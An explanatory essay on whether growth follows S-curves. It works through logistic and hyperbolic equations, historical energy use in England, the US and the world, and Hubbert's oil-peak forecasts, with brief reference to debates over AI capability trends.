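# Does technological progress follow an S-curve? The fossil fuel era as a test case, and where AI stands

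## What an S-curve is and how it differs from exponential growth

An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens towards a ceiling. In exponential growth, a quantity increases by a constant percentage per unit of time, so its doubling time stays the same however large it gets. Early on, the two can look alike. The total number of cases in an epidemic grows exponentially while nearly everyone is still uninfected, then slows and stops as fewer people are left to infect. The density of components on a computer chip also grew exponentially, but that growth lasted. Intel cofounder Gordon Moore predicted that the density would keep doubling, and according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), his observation held up for more than 50 years.

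Many measures of human capability, from energy use to travel speed, have had an exponential period like this. Should we expect such growth to level off, and can we tell when?

Today the question comes up mostly about AI. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, an AI model can complete. Researchers and investors study METR's chart for signs that the boom is slowing down or speeding up, according to The Indian Express. They disagree about what it shows. METR reads its data as exponential growth since 2019. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits a sigmoid to the same data and concludes that the inflection point, when absolute growth is fastest, has already passed.

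### Three growth equations

Write x for the quantity, t for time, and dx/dt for the amount that x gains per unit of time. Exponential growth is then

dx/dt = rx

where r is a constant. The assumption is that every unit of x adds as much to growth as every other unit, no matter how many there are already. Money at a fixed rate of interest behaves this way. The doubling time is 0.69/r, which at 7% a year comes to about ten years.

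Logistic growth adds a brake:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

K is the ceiling, and the bracket is the fraction of K not yet reached. While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches K, the bracket goes to zero and growth stops. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* (2021) explains the slowdown using the spread of a disease. If half the population has already caught it, half of the friends an infected person meets have too, so each case produces new cases at half the original rate.

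The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published this equation in 1838, after his teacher Adolphe Quetelet asked him to look into the impossible values that come from extrapolating exponential population growth. He named the curve "logistic" in 1845 without explaining why (Cramer, 2003, *The origins and development of the logit model*).

The logistic curve is the standard S-curve, but there are others. Its relative growth rate falls from the start, in proportion to the increase in x, so the slowdown is a mirror image of the take-off. Real growth need not slow this regularly. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* plots several alternatives, including one whose relative growth rate stays constant until late in the process, which makes the early part of the curve exponential.

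Hyperbolic growth goes the other way:

dx/dt = ax^(1+k), with a and k above zero

Here more x makes further growth easier. When k = 1, the percentage growth rate is ax, so it doubles whenever x doubles. The solution, x = 1/(a(T − t)), reaches infinity at a definite date T, and each doubling takes half the time remaining until then. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic trend must break before T.

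The famous case is world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two of his students fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population from the past 2,000 years, and announced in the journal *Science* that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The announcement was partly a joke, as the date is von Foerster's birthday. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that von Foerster's group used the equation above, with a best-fitting k of about 1. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the group reasoned that humans communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population is better at solving the problems that limit its growth.

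Silly as it sounds, the forecast did well until about 1993, when real population began to fall behind it. *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (Nautilus, 2026) reports on an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who writes that the hyperbolic curve consistently beat conventional demographic projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s. The trend broke because birth rates fell to slightly less than half their 1960 level, not because humanity ran out of food or space. The equation had no term for how many children people would choose to have.

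### A worked example

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and follows a logistic curve with r = 7% a year and a ceiling of 100. The last column of the table gives the level an exponential with the same start and r would reach in that year.

| Level | Year | Growth per year (%) | Growth per year (units) | Exponential in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.9 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 10 | 34 | 6.3 | 0.63 | 11 |
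| 25 | 50 | 5.3 | 1.31 | 33 |
| 50 | 66 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 99 |
| 90 | 97 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 891 |

The inflection point of a logistic curve comes at half the ceiling, here after about 66 years. Before then, the two growth columns move in opposite directions. By year 50, percentage growth has dropped by a quarter, but each year still adds more units than the one before. In year 66, percentage growth is half its original rate, and the yearly gain is at its largest. Someone who watched only the curve would think the boom was at its height, which is true in units but not in percentage terms.

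So percentage growth falls well before the curve looks flat. World population's percentage growth peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in a Slovenian news report, *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, but the population has kept rising, to about 8.3 billion. Von Foerster's curve required growth of roughly 1.5% a year in 1960 and 3% by 1993. Anyone comparing growth rates could have seen actual growth diverge from the forecast long before the population fell below it. By Willms's reckoning, the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, three decades after percentage growth peaked.

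How growth looks depends heavily on the chart. On a linear chart, equal heights stand for equal amounts, so the first 34 years of the example fall in the bottom tenth and the later growth seems to shoot up suddenly. An exponential, a hyperbola and the first half of a logistic curve all look like this, and few people could tell them apart by eye.

On a logarithmic chart, equal vertical distances represent equal ratios, so going from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as going from 50 to 100. An exponential becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, while a hyperbola bends upwards. A logistic curve bends downwards from the beginning, but at first so slightly that noise in the data can hide it. This makes the logarithmic chart better for spotting a fall in percentage growth, but in the example the inflection point does not stand out, and everything after it fits into the top 15% of the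 chart.

Plotting the percentage growth rate against the level is often clearer. Exponential growth then appears as a flat line, logistic growth as a straight line that falls to zero at K, and hyperbolic growth with k = 1 as a rising line. The drawback is that growth rates vary much more from year to year than levels do.

### What the vertical axis measures

Only a measured quantity can follow a curve, although people say that "a technology" follows an S-curve. One process usually has several quantities that can be measured.

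A flow is an amount per year, such as the energy a country uses in a year, and a cumulative total is everything up to now. If the cumulative total follows a logistic curve, the flow rises to a peak at the inflection point and then falls towards zero, as in the table's column of yearly units. In an epidemic, for example, new cases per week rise and fall while total cases follow an S-curve. If the flow itself follows an S-curve, the cumulative total keeps rising in a straight line after the flow levels off, for as long as the flow lasts. So anyone who calls oil use an S-curve should say which quantity they mean. They are predicting a plateau if they mean yearly use, but a fall in use to zero if they mean the total ever burned.

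The share of people who use a technology has to level off, since it cannot exceed 100%. Textbooks on the adoption of new products divide buyers into innovators, early adopters, the early majority, the late majority and laggards, and the inflection point comes between the two majorities. But we can infer little about total use from a levelling share. Once everyone owns a mobile phone, the ownership curve is flat, but the amount of data each phone handles may still be growing exponentially.

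The definition of a technical performance measure sets no upper limit, so any ceiling comes from physics or money. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay about the misuse of S-curves, gives the airspeed record as an example. According to the essay, the record rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limit, and has stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop the next generation.

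A score with a fixed maximum, such as the percentage of test questions an AI model answers correctly, can follow an S-curve even while the underlying ability grows exponentially. Suppose ability a grows at a constant rate, a = e^(rt), and the share of correct answers is a/(a + d), where d is the difficulty of the test. (Psychologists use a formula of this form to score exams.) Dividing top and bottom by a gives a score of 1/(1 + de^(−rt)), which is exactly a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The curve flattens only because the test has a maximum score. A harder test, with a larger d, would give the same curve at a later date.

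METR's chart avoids this problem because task length has no maximum, but the choice of tasks still matters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much slower progress than the benchmark tasks do.

### "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids"

The slogan that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve comes up in nearly every argument about exponential trends. *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves* (2025) argues that growth consumes resources, which are finite in any city, on any planet, and even in the reachable universe, so an exponential is always the wrong model of growth in the long run. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the slogan as annoying but technically true.

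If resources are finite, exponential growth has to end, but not necessarily in an S-curve. It could level off smoothly, as in an S-curve, but it could also stop abruptly or peak and decline.

Even if progress does follow an S-curve, this means only that some ceiling K exists, and K could be anywhere above the present level. In the worked example, a ceiling of 100 puts the inflection point at year 66, a ceiling of 1,000 at year 99, and a ceiling of one million at year 197. Each tenfold increase in K delays the inflection point by about 33 years. Yet after 20 years the curves with ceilings of 100 and one million are still close, at 3.9 and 4.1. Verhulst had the right general shape but calculated a ceiling of 6.6 million for the population of Belgium, which had reached 10.2 million when Cramer wrote. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, finds biases even in today's standard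 methods of estimating such curves.

If the concern is whether growth will reach a particular level, dangerous or useful, the height of the ceiling matters more than its existence. If that level is 60, an exponential reaches it in year 58 and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 reaches it in year 71, so the S-curve only delays it by 13 years. With a ceiling of 50, the logistic curve never reaches it. Someone who uses the slogan as reassurance needs the ceiling to be below that level, but the slogan doesn't specify the ceiling's height.

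People who expect a growth curve to bend tend to expect it to bend now. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects examples, including energy forecasters who predicted year after year that solar power's growth was about to level off, while it continued at the same rate. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that growth won't slow, as von Foerster did with his population curve.

The essay uses Lindy's Law to estimate when a trend will end if nobody understands the process behind it. This rule of thumb says that a trend will last, on average, about as long again as it already has. Counting seven years of AI scaling since 2019, the essay gets a 22% chance that the trend will end within another two years. Counting from 2017, a start date it also mentions, would make that 18%. The essay offers this method only as a way to guess when no other information is available.

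It is better to know what feeds the growth. *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves* also argues that a growth model is incomplete until it includes the inputs that cause the growth and the rate at which they run out, which is a much stronger demand than the slogan in its title. Knowing the inputs sometimes gives the ceiling but not the date of the inflection point. For example, a disease cannot infect more people than there are, so on the first day of an epidemic we know an upper limit on total cases but not when the inflection point will come.

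## How energy use grew in the fossil fuel era and where it slowed

### The limit before coal

Before people burned coal in quantity, a country's energy supply depended on its land. Heat came from firewood, and most mechanical work came from people, horses and oxen, which all lived on plants. Wind and water added a little. The historian Tony Wrigley called this an organic economy. Apart from standing timber, it could not use more energy in a year than plants captured from sunlight that year, so one could in principle calculate its maximum energy supply from its land area.

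Before fossil fuels, plants could supply only a limited amount of energy. Warde (2024) writes in *The organic economy* that each hectare receives over 50,000 gigajoules (GJ) of sunlight a year, while a well-fed adult eats about 4 GJ of food. But plants convert only 0.1% of the sunlight, people cannot digest most of what grows, and the same land also had to supply fuel, timber, wool and fodder. In *The Path to Sustained Growth*, Wrigley assumes a higher conversion rate of 0.35% and estimates that all the plants of England and Wales captured the energy equivalent of 56 million tons of coal a year, though he adds that the real limit was much lower.

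Adam Smith and David Ricardo knew about this ceiling, though they described it in terms of land and not energy. More output required more produce from the land, which meant farming worse land or working the same land harder, so the returns to labour and capital had to fall. Ricardo concluded in 1817 that the resulting standstill would be permanent. As Wrigley points out in an article for the economics site VoxEU, their reasoning was excellent for the economy they had in mind. His figures for England and Wales, in petajoules (millions of GJ) a year, show that the country had already left it:

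| Decade | Coal | All other sources | Total | Growth of total since previous row (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 7 | 58 | 65 | |
| 1700–09 | 84 | 85 | 169 | 0.7 |
| 1750–59 | 141 | 90 | 231 | 0.6 |
| 1800–09 | 409 | 108 | 517 | 1.6 |
| 1850–59 | 1,689 | 146 | 1,835 | 2.6 |

When Ricardo wrote, coal supplied about four fifths of the country's energy. By the 1850s, total energy use had passed Wrigley's ceiling of 56 million tons of coal, or roughly 1,640 petajoules. Using Warde's figure of 0.1% instead lowers the ceiling to about 470 petajoules, which the country passed around 1800. Energy from the old sources stayed within the limit, growing by a factor of two and a half in almost three centuries, while energy from coal grew by a factor of more than 240.

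Coal lifted the limit because it stores energy from millions of years of plant growth, which people can use as fast as they can mine it. Deep mines were difficult to dig because they flooded. The first steam engines, in the eighteenth century, burned coal mainly to pump water and lift loads in coal mines. This created a feedback loop in which coal powered the pumps and the pumps let miners reach deeper seams, which supplied more coal. Such a loop tends to produce exponential growth.

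But the loop cannot have started the growth, because Londoners burned coal from the Tyne in their fireplaces long before anyone had a steam engine. *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, an essay on the blog Soft Machines, puts the growth of English coal use at about 1.7% a year from 1560 to 1800 and attributes the early growth to demand for heat. According to Warde, coal was cheap because a miner could provide more energy than a woodcutter and because coal weighs less than wood for the same heat.

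Growth in coal use sped up after the engines arrived, from about 1% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century to 2.2% in the second half and 2.9% in the first half of the nineteenth. A feedback would produce this acceleration, but by then steam engines were also driving factories, and later locomotives, and the population was growing quickly. The table isn't enough to separate these causes. The engine certainly removed a second limit, though. Until then, coal could only provide heat, and nearly all work still required muscle.

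### The Henry Adams curve

In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, the American historian Henry Adams tried to measure how fast energy use was growing. He estimated that the world's coal output, "in the form of utilized power", doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. Part of that increase came from better engines. Adams thought that the engines of 1900 got three or four times the power from each ton that those of 1840 had, so the tonnage must have grown 16 to 21 times, or about 5% a year.

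Adams checked his rate against ocean steamers. He started with the 30,000 horsepower of an Atlantic steamer in 1905 and halved it for every ten years back to 1835. This gave 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough. The check is loose because he names no actual ship from 1835.

*Possible Material Outcomes of Solar Power Revolution* (2021) reports that the total power of the engines and other prime movers in US industry and transport grew 840-fold between 1849 and 1955, or 6.6% a year, which is close to Adams's rate. But installed power overstates the work done, because a car sits idle most of the day and rarely runs at full power. According to *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021), the mechanical energy that Americans produced grew 195-fold between 1850 and 1956, or 5.1% a year.

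J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and futurist, named the "Henry Adams curve" in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* He extended Adams's trend back to the first steam engines 300 years ago and described it as growth of about 7% a year in the usable energy available to civilisation. He split the 7% into three parts:

- 3% from population growth
- 2% from greater efficiency
- 2% from greater energy use per person

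Growth of 7% a year is much too high for total energy use over 300 years. At that rate, England's energy supply would have grown about 25,000-fold between the 1700s and the 1850s, but it actually grew elevenfold. Better engines are far from enough to explain the difference. The rate does fit steam power, which started from almost nothing. The components of the 7% didn't stay constant either. The US population grew by about 3% a year until the Civil War but by little more than 1% in the 1960s, and thermodynamics limits how efficient engines can become.

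Hall's famous chart shows only energy use per person in the United States. This grew steadily at 2% a year until the 1970s and then flattened, and Hall blames the flattening for much of the disappointing technological progress since.

*The Gee-Whiz Energy Graph* (2022), an essay on how writers have presented these data, finds three faults with the chart. Its vertical axis starts at 2 kilowatts (kW) per person instead of zero, which more than doubles the apparent relative increase. The smooth curve is a 2% exponential that Hall moved up by 2.5 kW to make it fit. He justified the move by leaving out firewood, the country's largest energy source until the 1880s.

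Counting wood, Americans used about 4 kW each throughout the nineteenth century. Use rose in spurts from 1897, with a deep dip in the Great Depression, and peaked in 1979 at 12 kW, three times the nineteenth-century level. It had fallen to about 10 kW when the essay appeared. Growth averaged 1.4% a year from 1897 to 1973. One magazine article that reprinted the chart claimed that energy use per person had grown by 7% a year for centuries, which the editors later corrected to 2%.

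Hall leaves out wood because fireplaces did no mechanical work and heated so badly that Thomas Jefferson had to break the ice on his washbasin on winter mornings. But people also burned coal for heat. In data that count coal but not wood, a family that switched from a wood stove to a coal stove appears to go from using no energy to using a lot, and some of the steep early growth comes from this switch. A study of engines should leave out heating with either fuel.

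Still, the flattening appears even on an undistorted axis with all the wood included. It would have surprised Adams. Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?* describes how he at first expected horsepower to reach its limits and coal to run out, but changed his mind when he saw electric dynamos at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. In *A Law of Acceleration* he mocked the scientists of fifty years earlier for assuming that the growth could not last, and predicted that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

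### Three curves for US energy use, and a test

The physicist Tom Murphy drew an exponential curve through several centuries of data on US energy use to show how absurd it would be to extend it indefinitely. A reader pointed out that the data no longer followed the curve, so in 2011 Murphy tried to find out which curve they were following. Growth of 3% a year fits the data well until about 1980, after which actual use is lower.

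So Murphy fitted two more curves. In the first, yearly use P levels off at a ceiling K:

P = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the inflection point. This would suit a country that moved to sources it could use indefinitely. In the second, the S-curve is the cumulative total, as it would be for a finite resource, and yearly use peaks at M in year t₀:

P = 4M e^(−r(t − t₀)) / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))²

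The geologist M. King Hubbert assumed a curve of this shape when he forecast the peak of oil production.

Murphy fitted each curve twice, once on a logarithmic scale and once on a linear scale. On the logarithmic scale, a 10% error in 1750 counts as much as one in 2000, so the distant past has a lot of influence. Recent decades dominate the linear fit because only absolute errors count. He gave the results in terawatts (TW). One terawatt for a year is about 30 quadrillion British thermal units, or "quads", the unit used in US statistics.

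| Curve | Logarithmic fit | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3.0% a year | 1.8% a year |
| Levelling off | ceiling 4.4 TW, inflection 1973 | ceiling 4.2 TW, inflection 1971 |
| Finite resource | peak 3.1 TW in 2009 | peak 3.4 TW in 2013 |

US use was then about 3 TW. Both S-curves fitted recent decades far better than the exponential did, and about equally well. Under one, the country would use more energy for the rest of the century, while under the other its use would start a long decline at about that time. Murphy didn't choose between them. He took the result as a warning against extrapolating from any curve, and thought reality would probably follow none of the three.

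We now have about fifteen more years of data, but they aren't directly comparable with Murphy's because the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has changed how it counts renewable electricity. Its *Monthly Energy Review* (2026) gives a total of 96.5 quads for 2025, or 3.2 TW. Murphy's data counted a kilowatt-hour from a wind turbine or a dam as the amount of fossil fuel a power station would have burned to produce it. Since September 2023, according to EIA's *Changes to the Monthly Energy Review (MER)*, the agency has counted only the energy in the electricity itself, 3,412 Btu per kilowatt-hour. The old factor was 9,213 Btu in 2017, according to Energy Global's *EIA offers two approaches to compare renewable electricity generation with other sources*, so the same wind power used to count 2.7 times as much. EIA also revised all past years, which lowers every total but lowers recent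 ones most.

Converting the 2025 figure back to the old basis with the 2017 factor raises it to about 103 quads, or 3.4 TW. The next table compares this with Murphy's curves, assuming r is between 3% and 4% a year. The ranges cover both of his fits.

| | Use in 2025 (quads) | Change from 2010 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | 106 to 117 | +9% to +10% |
| Finite resource | 84 to 98 | −3% to −10% |
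| Actual, old counting | about 103 | about +5% |
| Actual, new counting | 96.5 | +1% |

The exponential curve was far too high, since growth of 3% a year from 1980 would have brought the country to nearly 290 quads. Actual use on the old counting basis lies between the two S-curves, a little closer to the one that levels off. Comparing the curves with 96.5 quads, the figure on the new basis, would wrongly suggest that the finite-resource curve fit best.

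Another reason to reject that curve is that it assumes depletion drives the decline. US fossil fuel production rose by 63% between 2005 and 2025, reaching a record high, while consumption fell by 7%.

The levelling-off curve has the better shape, but its ceiling looks too high. If the real ceiling is close to the present 3.4 TW, the country passed the inflection point, at half that level, in the mid-1960s rather than in 1973. The data don't guarantee a ceiling there, however. On the new basis, energy use in 2025 was still below the 2007 record of 99 quads, according to EIA's *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (2026). On the old basis, 2025 probably set a new record. Use in the first half of 2026 was 0.7% lower than a year earlier.

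### The United States and the world

Growth in US energy use slowed in two steps. Based on EIA figures, energy use grew 3.4% a year between 1950 and 1970, 1.3% a year between 1970 and 2000, and not at all between 2000 and 2025. Under the old counting method, the last figure would be about 0.2% a year, so the change in method exaggerates the plateau only slightly.

World energy use is still growing, but more slowly than it once did. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* reports that it rose by 1.7% in 2025 and passed 600 exajoules (EJ, billions of GJ) for the first time. Oil, coal, gas, nuclear, and wind and solar all set records. According to *Possible Material Outcomes of Solar Power Revolution*, world primary energy, meaning energy as taken from nature before conversion losses, grew from 71 to 162 trillion kilowatt-hours between 1973 and 2017, or 1.9%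 a year. Before 1973 it had grown about twice as fast.

World energy use grew by roughly 4% a year between the early 1950s and 1973, from about 100 EJ to 256 EJ. The 100 EJ figure is an estimate based on the 2025 total, which comes from the 75th edition of the Statistical Review of World Energy. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* notes that energy use has grown sixfold since the first edition. The growth rate is approximate because the 100 EJ and 256 EJ figures don't count exactly the same sources.

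| Growth (% a year) | Before 1973 | After 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US, total | 3.4 (1950–70) | 0.7 (1970–2025) |
| US, per person | 1.4 (1897–1973) | −0.4 (1979–2022) |
| World, total | about 4 (1951–73) | 1.9 (1973–2017) |
| World, per person | about 2 (1951–73) | 0.4 (1973–2017) |

The last row uses world populations of about 2.6 billion in 1951, 3.9 billion in 1973 and 7.6 billion in 2017. Population growth therefore accounts for most of the increase in world energy use since 1973. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) gives world averages per person of 18 GJ a year before industrialisation, 27 GJ between 1850 and 1950, and 76 GJ in 2021. The 2021 average is about 2.4 kW, a quarter of the American level.

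The same work puts the world total for 2021 at around 600 EJ, which seems to contradict the record of 2025 because the two figures were, again, counted differently. *Fossil Fuels Still Dominate Despite Renewable Growth* (2025) reports that the Statistical Review replaced primary energy consumption with total energy supply in its 2025 edition. Levels from before and after the switch are therefore not comparable.

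Jarvis, Jarvis and Hewitt (2015), in *Resource acquisition, distribution and end-use efficiencies and the growth of industrial society*, see no lasting slowdown in the world data. They joined two data series to cover energy use from 1850 to 2010, including energy from wood and food, and fitted a straight line to its logarithm. The slope gives a growth rate of 2.4% a year, with a 95% margin of 0.08 percentage points.

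They also propose an explanation. As an economy expands, its pipelines, roads and cables get longer, and a growing share of energy goes into moving things around. In their data, when primary energy doubles, the energy that reaches its final use rises by only 68%. This alone would slow growth, but they suggest that improvements in how people obtain and use energy have cancelled out the effect. They also suggest that the 2.4% rate reflects a tendency to optimise energy use over a human working lifetime, though they acknowledge that this is conjecture.

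The sixfold growth since the early 1950s also averages 2.4% a year, matching Jarvis and colleagues' figure. But growth averaged about 4% a year before 1973 and less than 2% after. If use had grown by 2.4% a year from 1973, it would have reached 202 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2017, a quarter more than it did. Jarvis and colleagues could reply that energy use rose above its long-term trend during the post-war boom and has since returned to it. A longer period of slow growth would be evidence against them, but one speed-up and slowdown over 70 years is not enough to decide whether they are right.

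The beginning of their series is also uncertain. Extending 2.4% annual growth back from 600 EJ in 2021 gives only about 10 EJ for 1850, whereas *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* gives 18 EJ for the pre-industrial world. Growth from 18 EJ to 600 EJ over the same period would average 2% a year. Nineteenth-century energy came mostly from wood, which few people bought in markets that kept records. According to *An energy-based macroeconomic model validated by global historical series since 1820* (2020), most economic surveys ignored wood until the 2010s.

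Jarvis and colleagues mention one researcher, Tim Garrett, who instead thinks the growth rate of energy use has increased since 1850. He used world economic output as a stand-in for energy use, which works poorly for recent decades because, as Rice University reports, the economy grew fourteenfold while energy use grew sixfold.

### Why growth slowed in the 1970s

Energy prices best explain why growth in US energy use slowed when it did, but not why it never fully recovered. The more convincing reason for the lasting slowdown is that demand for the main uses of energy was nearing saturation while efficiency kept improving.

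After oil prices jumped in 1973 and again in 1979, Americans cut their petroleum use by a tenth between 1980 and 1985, and their total energy use fell by 2%. Energy use grew again once oil was cheap, by 1.8% a year from 1985 to 2000, but this was only half the rate of the 1950s and 1960s. After 2000, fracking made natural gas cheaper and more plentiful, but total energy use stayed flat, which suggests that price alone doesn't explain the slowdown.

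EPRINC, an energy policy research group, calculates that the US economy used 30% as much energy per dollar of output in 2025 as in 1949. Most of that drop came after 1970. Between 1950 and 1970, output grew by just under 4% a year and energy use by 3.4%, so energy per dollar fell by only about 0.5% a year. To reach 30% of the 1949 level by 2025, it must have fallen by about 2% a year from 1970 on.

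Yet greater efficiency does not by itself reduce energy use. In Adams's period, engines got three or four times as much power from a ton of coal, and people burned at least sixteen times as many tons. Economists call this Jevons's paradox. An engine that needs less fuel is cheaper to run, so people find more uses for it. Efficiency saves energy overall only if people don't want much more of what the energy provides.

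In the United States, the number of cars rose from 8 million in 1920 to more than 50 million by 1950, when almost every home had electricity. Energy use kept growing quickly for another two decades as people drove further and bought more appliances, but there is a limit to how much heating a household needs and how many hours a person can drive. Energy use per person fell by 13% between 2000 and 2009 and then held steady until 2019, according to the energy efficiency organisation ACEEE (2020).

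Energy use per person varies too much between countries to suggest a natural limit to how much energy a person wants. The American Geosciences Institute lists use per person in 2015, in millions of Btu, as 401 in Canada, 154 in France and 124 in the United Kingdom. In the United States it was about 295. If demand has reached a limit in all four countries, that limit depends on distances, climate, prices and the size of houses. New uses can also raise the limit. EIA expects US electricity demand to grow faster through 2027 than at any time since 2000, mostly because of data centres.

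Trade explains only a small part of the American slowdown. If a factory moves from Ohio to China, its energy use no longer counts in US statistics, even though Americans still buy its products. But had US energy use per person kept growing by 1.4% a year after 1973, it would now be about 24 kW instead of 10. To explain that gap, imports would have to account for 14 kW per American, or 150 EJ a year, which is a quarter of all the energy the world uses. Moving factories between countries also can't explain why growth in world energy use per person fell from about 2% to 0.4% a year.

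Hall blames regulation and the culture behind it. He argues that rules made nuclear plants ten times as expensive and that cheap nuclear power would have kept the country on the Henry Adams curve. The timing partly fits. US nuclear output has barely grown since 2000, but in the first three decades of the slowdown, from 1970 to 2000, it grew from almost nothing to 7.9 quads, a quarter of the increase in total energy use.

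The country does not look short of energy today either. In 2025 it produced 107 quads, used 96.5 and exported 11 more than it imported. France also fits Hall's argument poorly. It built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity, yet the French use about half as much energy per person as Americans do. Hall could answer that French nuclear power was never cheap enough to make new uses such as flying cars worthwhile. No country has had energy that cheap, so this version of his argument is untested.

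## Forecasts of peak coal and peak oil

Energy use in the United States levelled off while fuel was still plentiful, although many forecasters had expected growth to end because coal or oil ran short. Their argument starts from the fact that fossil fuels took about 500 million years to form and so can't be replaced on a human timescale. The best-known version is in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), a paper that Hubbert, a Shell geologist, read to an oil industry meeting in Texas.

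### How a fixed stock produces a peak

Yearly output is zero before the first well and zero again when the stock is gone, so it has to rise and fall in between. On a chart of yearly output against time, the area under the curve is the total amount extracted, which cannot exceed the stock. Hubbert used this limit to draw his curve for US crude oil. Each grid rectangle on his chart stood for 25 billion barrels. If the country would produce 150 billion barrels in all, the area under the curve had to equal six rectangles, and production up to 1956 had already filled two of them.

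Fast growth in production uses up a finite stock sooner than people expect. US crude output grew by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. The country took 80 years to produce the first half of the oil it had pumped by the end of 1955, and 16 years to produce the second half.

The drawing rule allows a curve of any shape, even one with several peaks. A logistic curve makes the forecast definite. Let Q be cumulative output, K the total that people will ever extract, and P yearly output. If Q follows a logistic curve, then

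P = dQ/dt = rQ(1 − Q/K)

At first, output grows with Q because past production pays for new wells and teaches geologists where to look. Later the bracket takes over, as less is left and what remains is harder to reach. A logistic curve has its inflection point at half the ceiling, and differentiating P with respect to Q shows why:

dP/dQ = r(1 − 2Q/K)

This is zero when Q = K/2, so output peaks when half the stock is gone. The peak rate is rK/4, and the decline mirrors the rise. Murphy fitted the same bell curve to US energy use, and it would apply to any fixed stock that people use up, perhaps including the human-written text that companies train AI models on.

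Anyone who knows Q and P at one date and has an estimate of K can now calculate when the peak will come. Rearranging the first equation gives r = P/(Q(1 − Q/K)), and the number of years to the peak is ln((K − Q)/Q)/r. By January 1956 the United States had produced 52.5 billion barrels, including 2.42 billion in 1955. Hubbert drew his curves by hand, without a logistic equation, but the equation gives almost the same dates:

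| K (billion barrels) | r (% a year) | Peak by the equation | Peak as Hubbert drew it | Peak output by the equation (billion barrels a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 7.1 | late 1964 | about 1965 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 6.3 | 1972 | about 1970 | 3.1 |
| 590 | 5.1 | about 2002 | | 7.5 |

The figure of 150 billion barrels was Hubbert's own estimate. He took another geologist's figure of 110 billion for oil on land, raised it to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved, and added 20 billion for oil offshore. He used the 200 billion figure to test how much an error would matter. According to AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's curve piqued interest*, he chose the extra 50 billion arbitrarily, to allow for better technology. It equalled eight more fields the size of East Texas, yet it delayed the peak on his graph by only about five years.

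The last row of the table uses one of the rival estimates in Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament*. In 1962 Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey called an estimate of 590 billion barrels conservative, and his own reasoning implied up to 1,000 billion. A stock that large would put the peak in the twenty-first century.

Hubbert could date the US oil peak within a narrow range because, on his estimate, the country had already used a third of its oil and output was still rising. The same method gave hardly any information about when coal would peak, because the world had mined less than 4% of its recoverable coal. Hubbert had to assume that output would peak at three times the 1956 rate to arrive at a date around 2150. He calculated that the coal would last about 1,250 years if output stayed constant.

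### The US peak and the shale boom

US oil output peaked in November 1970 at 10 million barrels a day, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. Hubbert had drawn curves for two possible totals of US oil. The curve for 200 billion barrels peaked in the right year but was too low, since he expected 3 billion barrels in 1970 and the country produced 3.5 billion. The curve for 150 billion barrels, his own estimate, peaked five years too early.

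After 1970, US crude oil output fell for most of four decades, to roughly 5 million barrels a day in 2008. It then rose faster than ever before and passed the 1970 record in 2018. EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) gives 13.7 million barrels a day for 2025, another record, and forecasts 13.8 million for 2026.

Wikipedia's *Hubbert peak theory* describes the larger forecast as a logistic curve with r = 6% and a peak in 1970. The next table compares that curve with actual output, in millions of barrels a day.

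| Year | Hubbert's curve (200 billion barrels) | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| 2008 | 2.8 | about 5 |
| 2025 | 1.1 | 13.7 |

In 2025 the country produced twelve times as much oil as the curve predicted. The curve had the date of the peak right, but it was already far too low by 2008, before shale oil added much to production, because production had fallen much more slowly than it rose.

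The new oil came from shale and similar rock, which is so dense that oil barely flows through it to an ordinary well. Companies learned to drill sideways along a layer of this rock and crack it with water at high pressure. The Permian region of Texas and New Mexico, where people have pumped oil since the 1920s, now supplies about half of US output.

Hubbert had seen a smaller second wave like this in Illinois. Glacial debris covers most of the rock there, so geologists at first found oil only where they could study the surface. They made most of the discoveries possible with this method within about five years of 1905, and output then declined for 25 years. In 1937 companies began to explore with seismographs, which detect structures underground, and by 1940 output had reached a second peak well above the first. Hubbert expected a third wave in the state. A single bell curve fitted to Illinois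 output in 1930 would have missed the second wave, and Hubbert later made the same mistake for the country as a whole.

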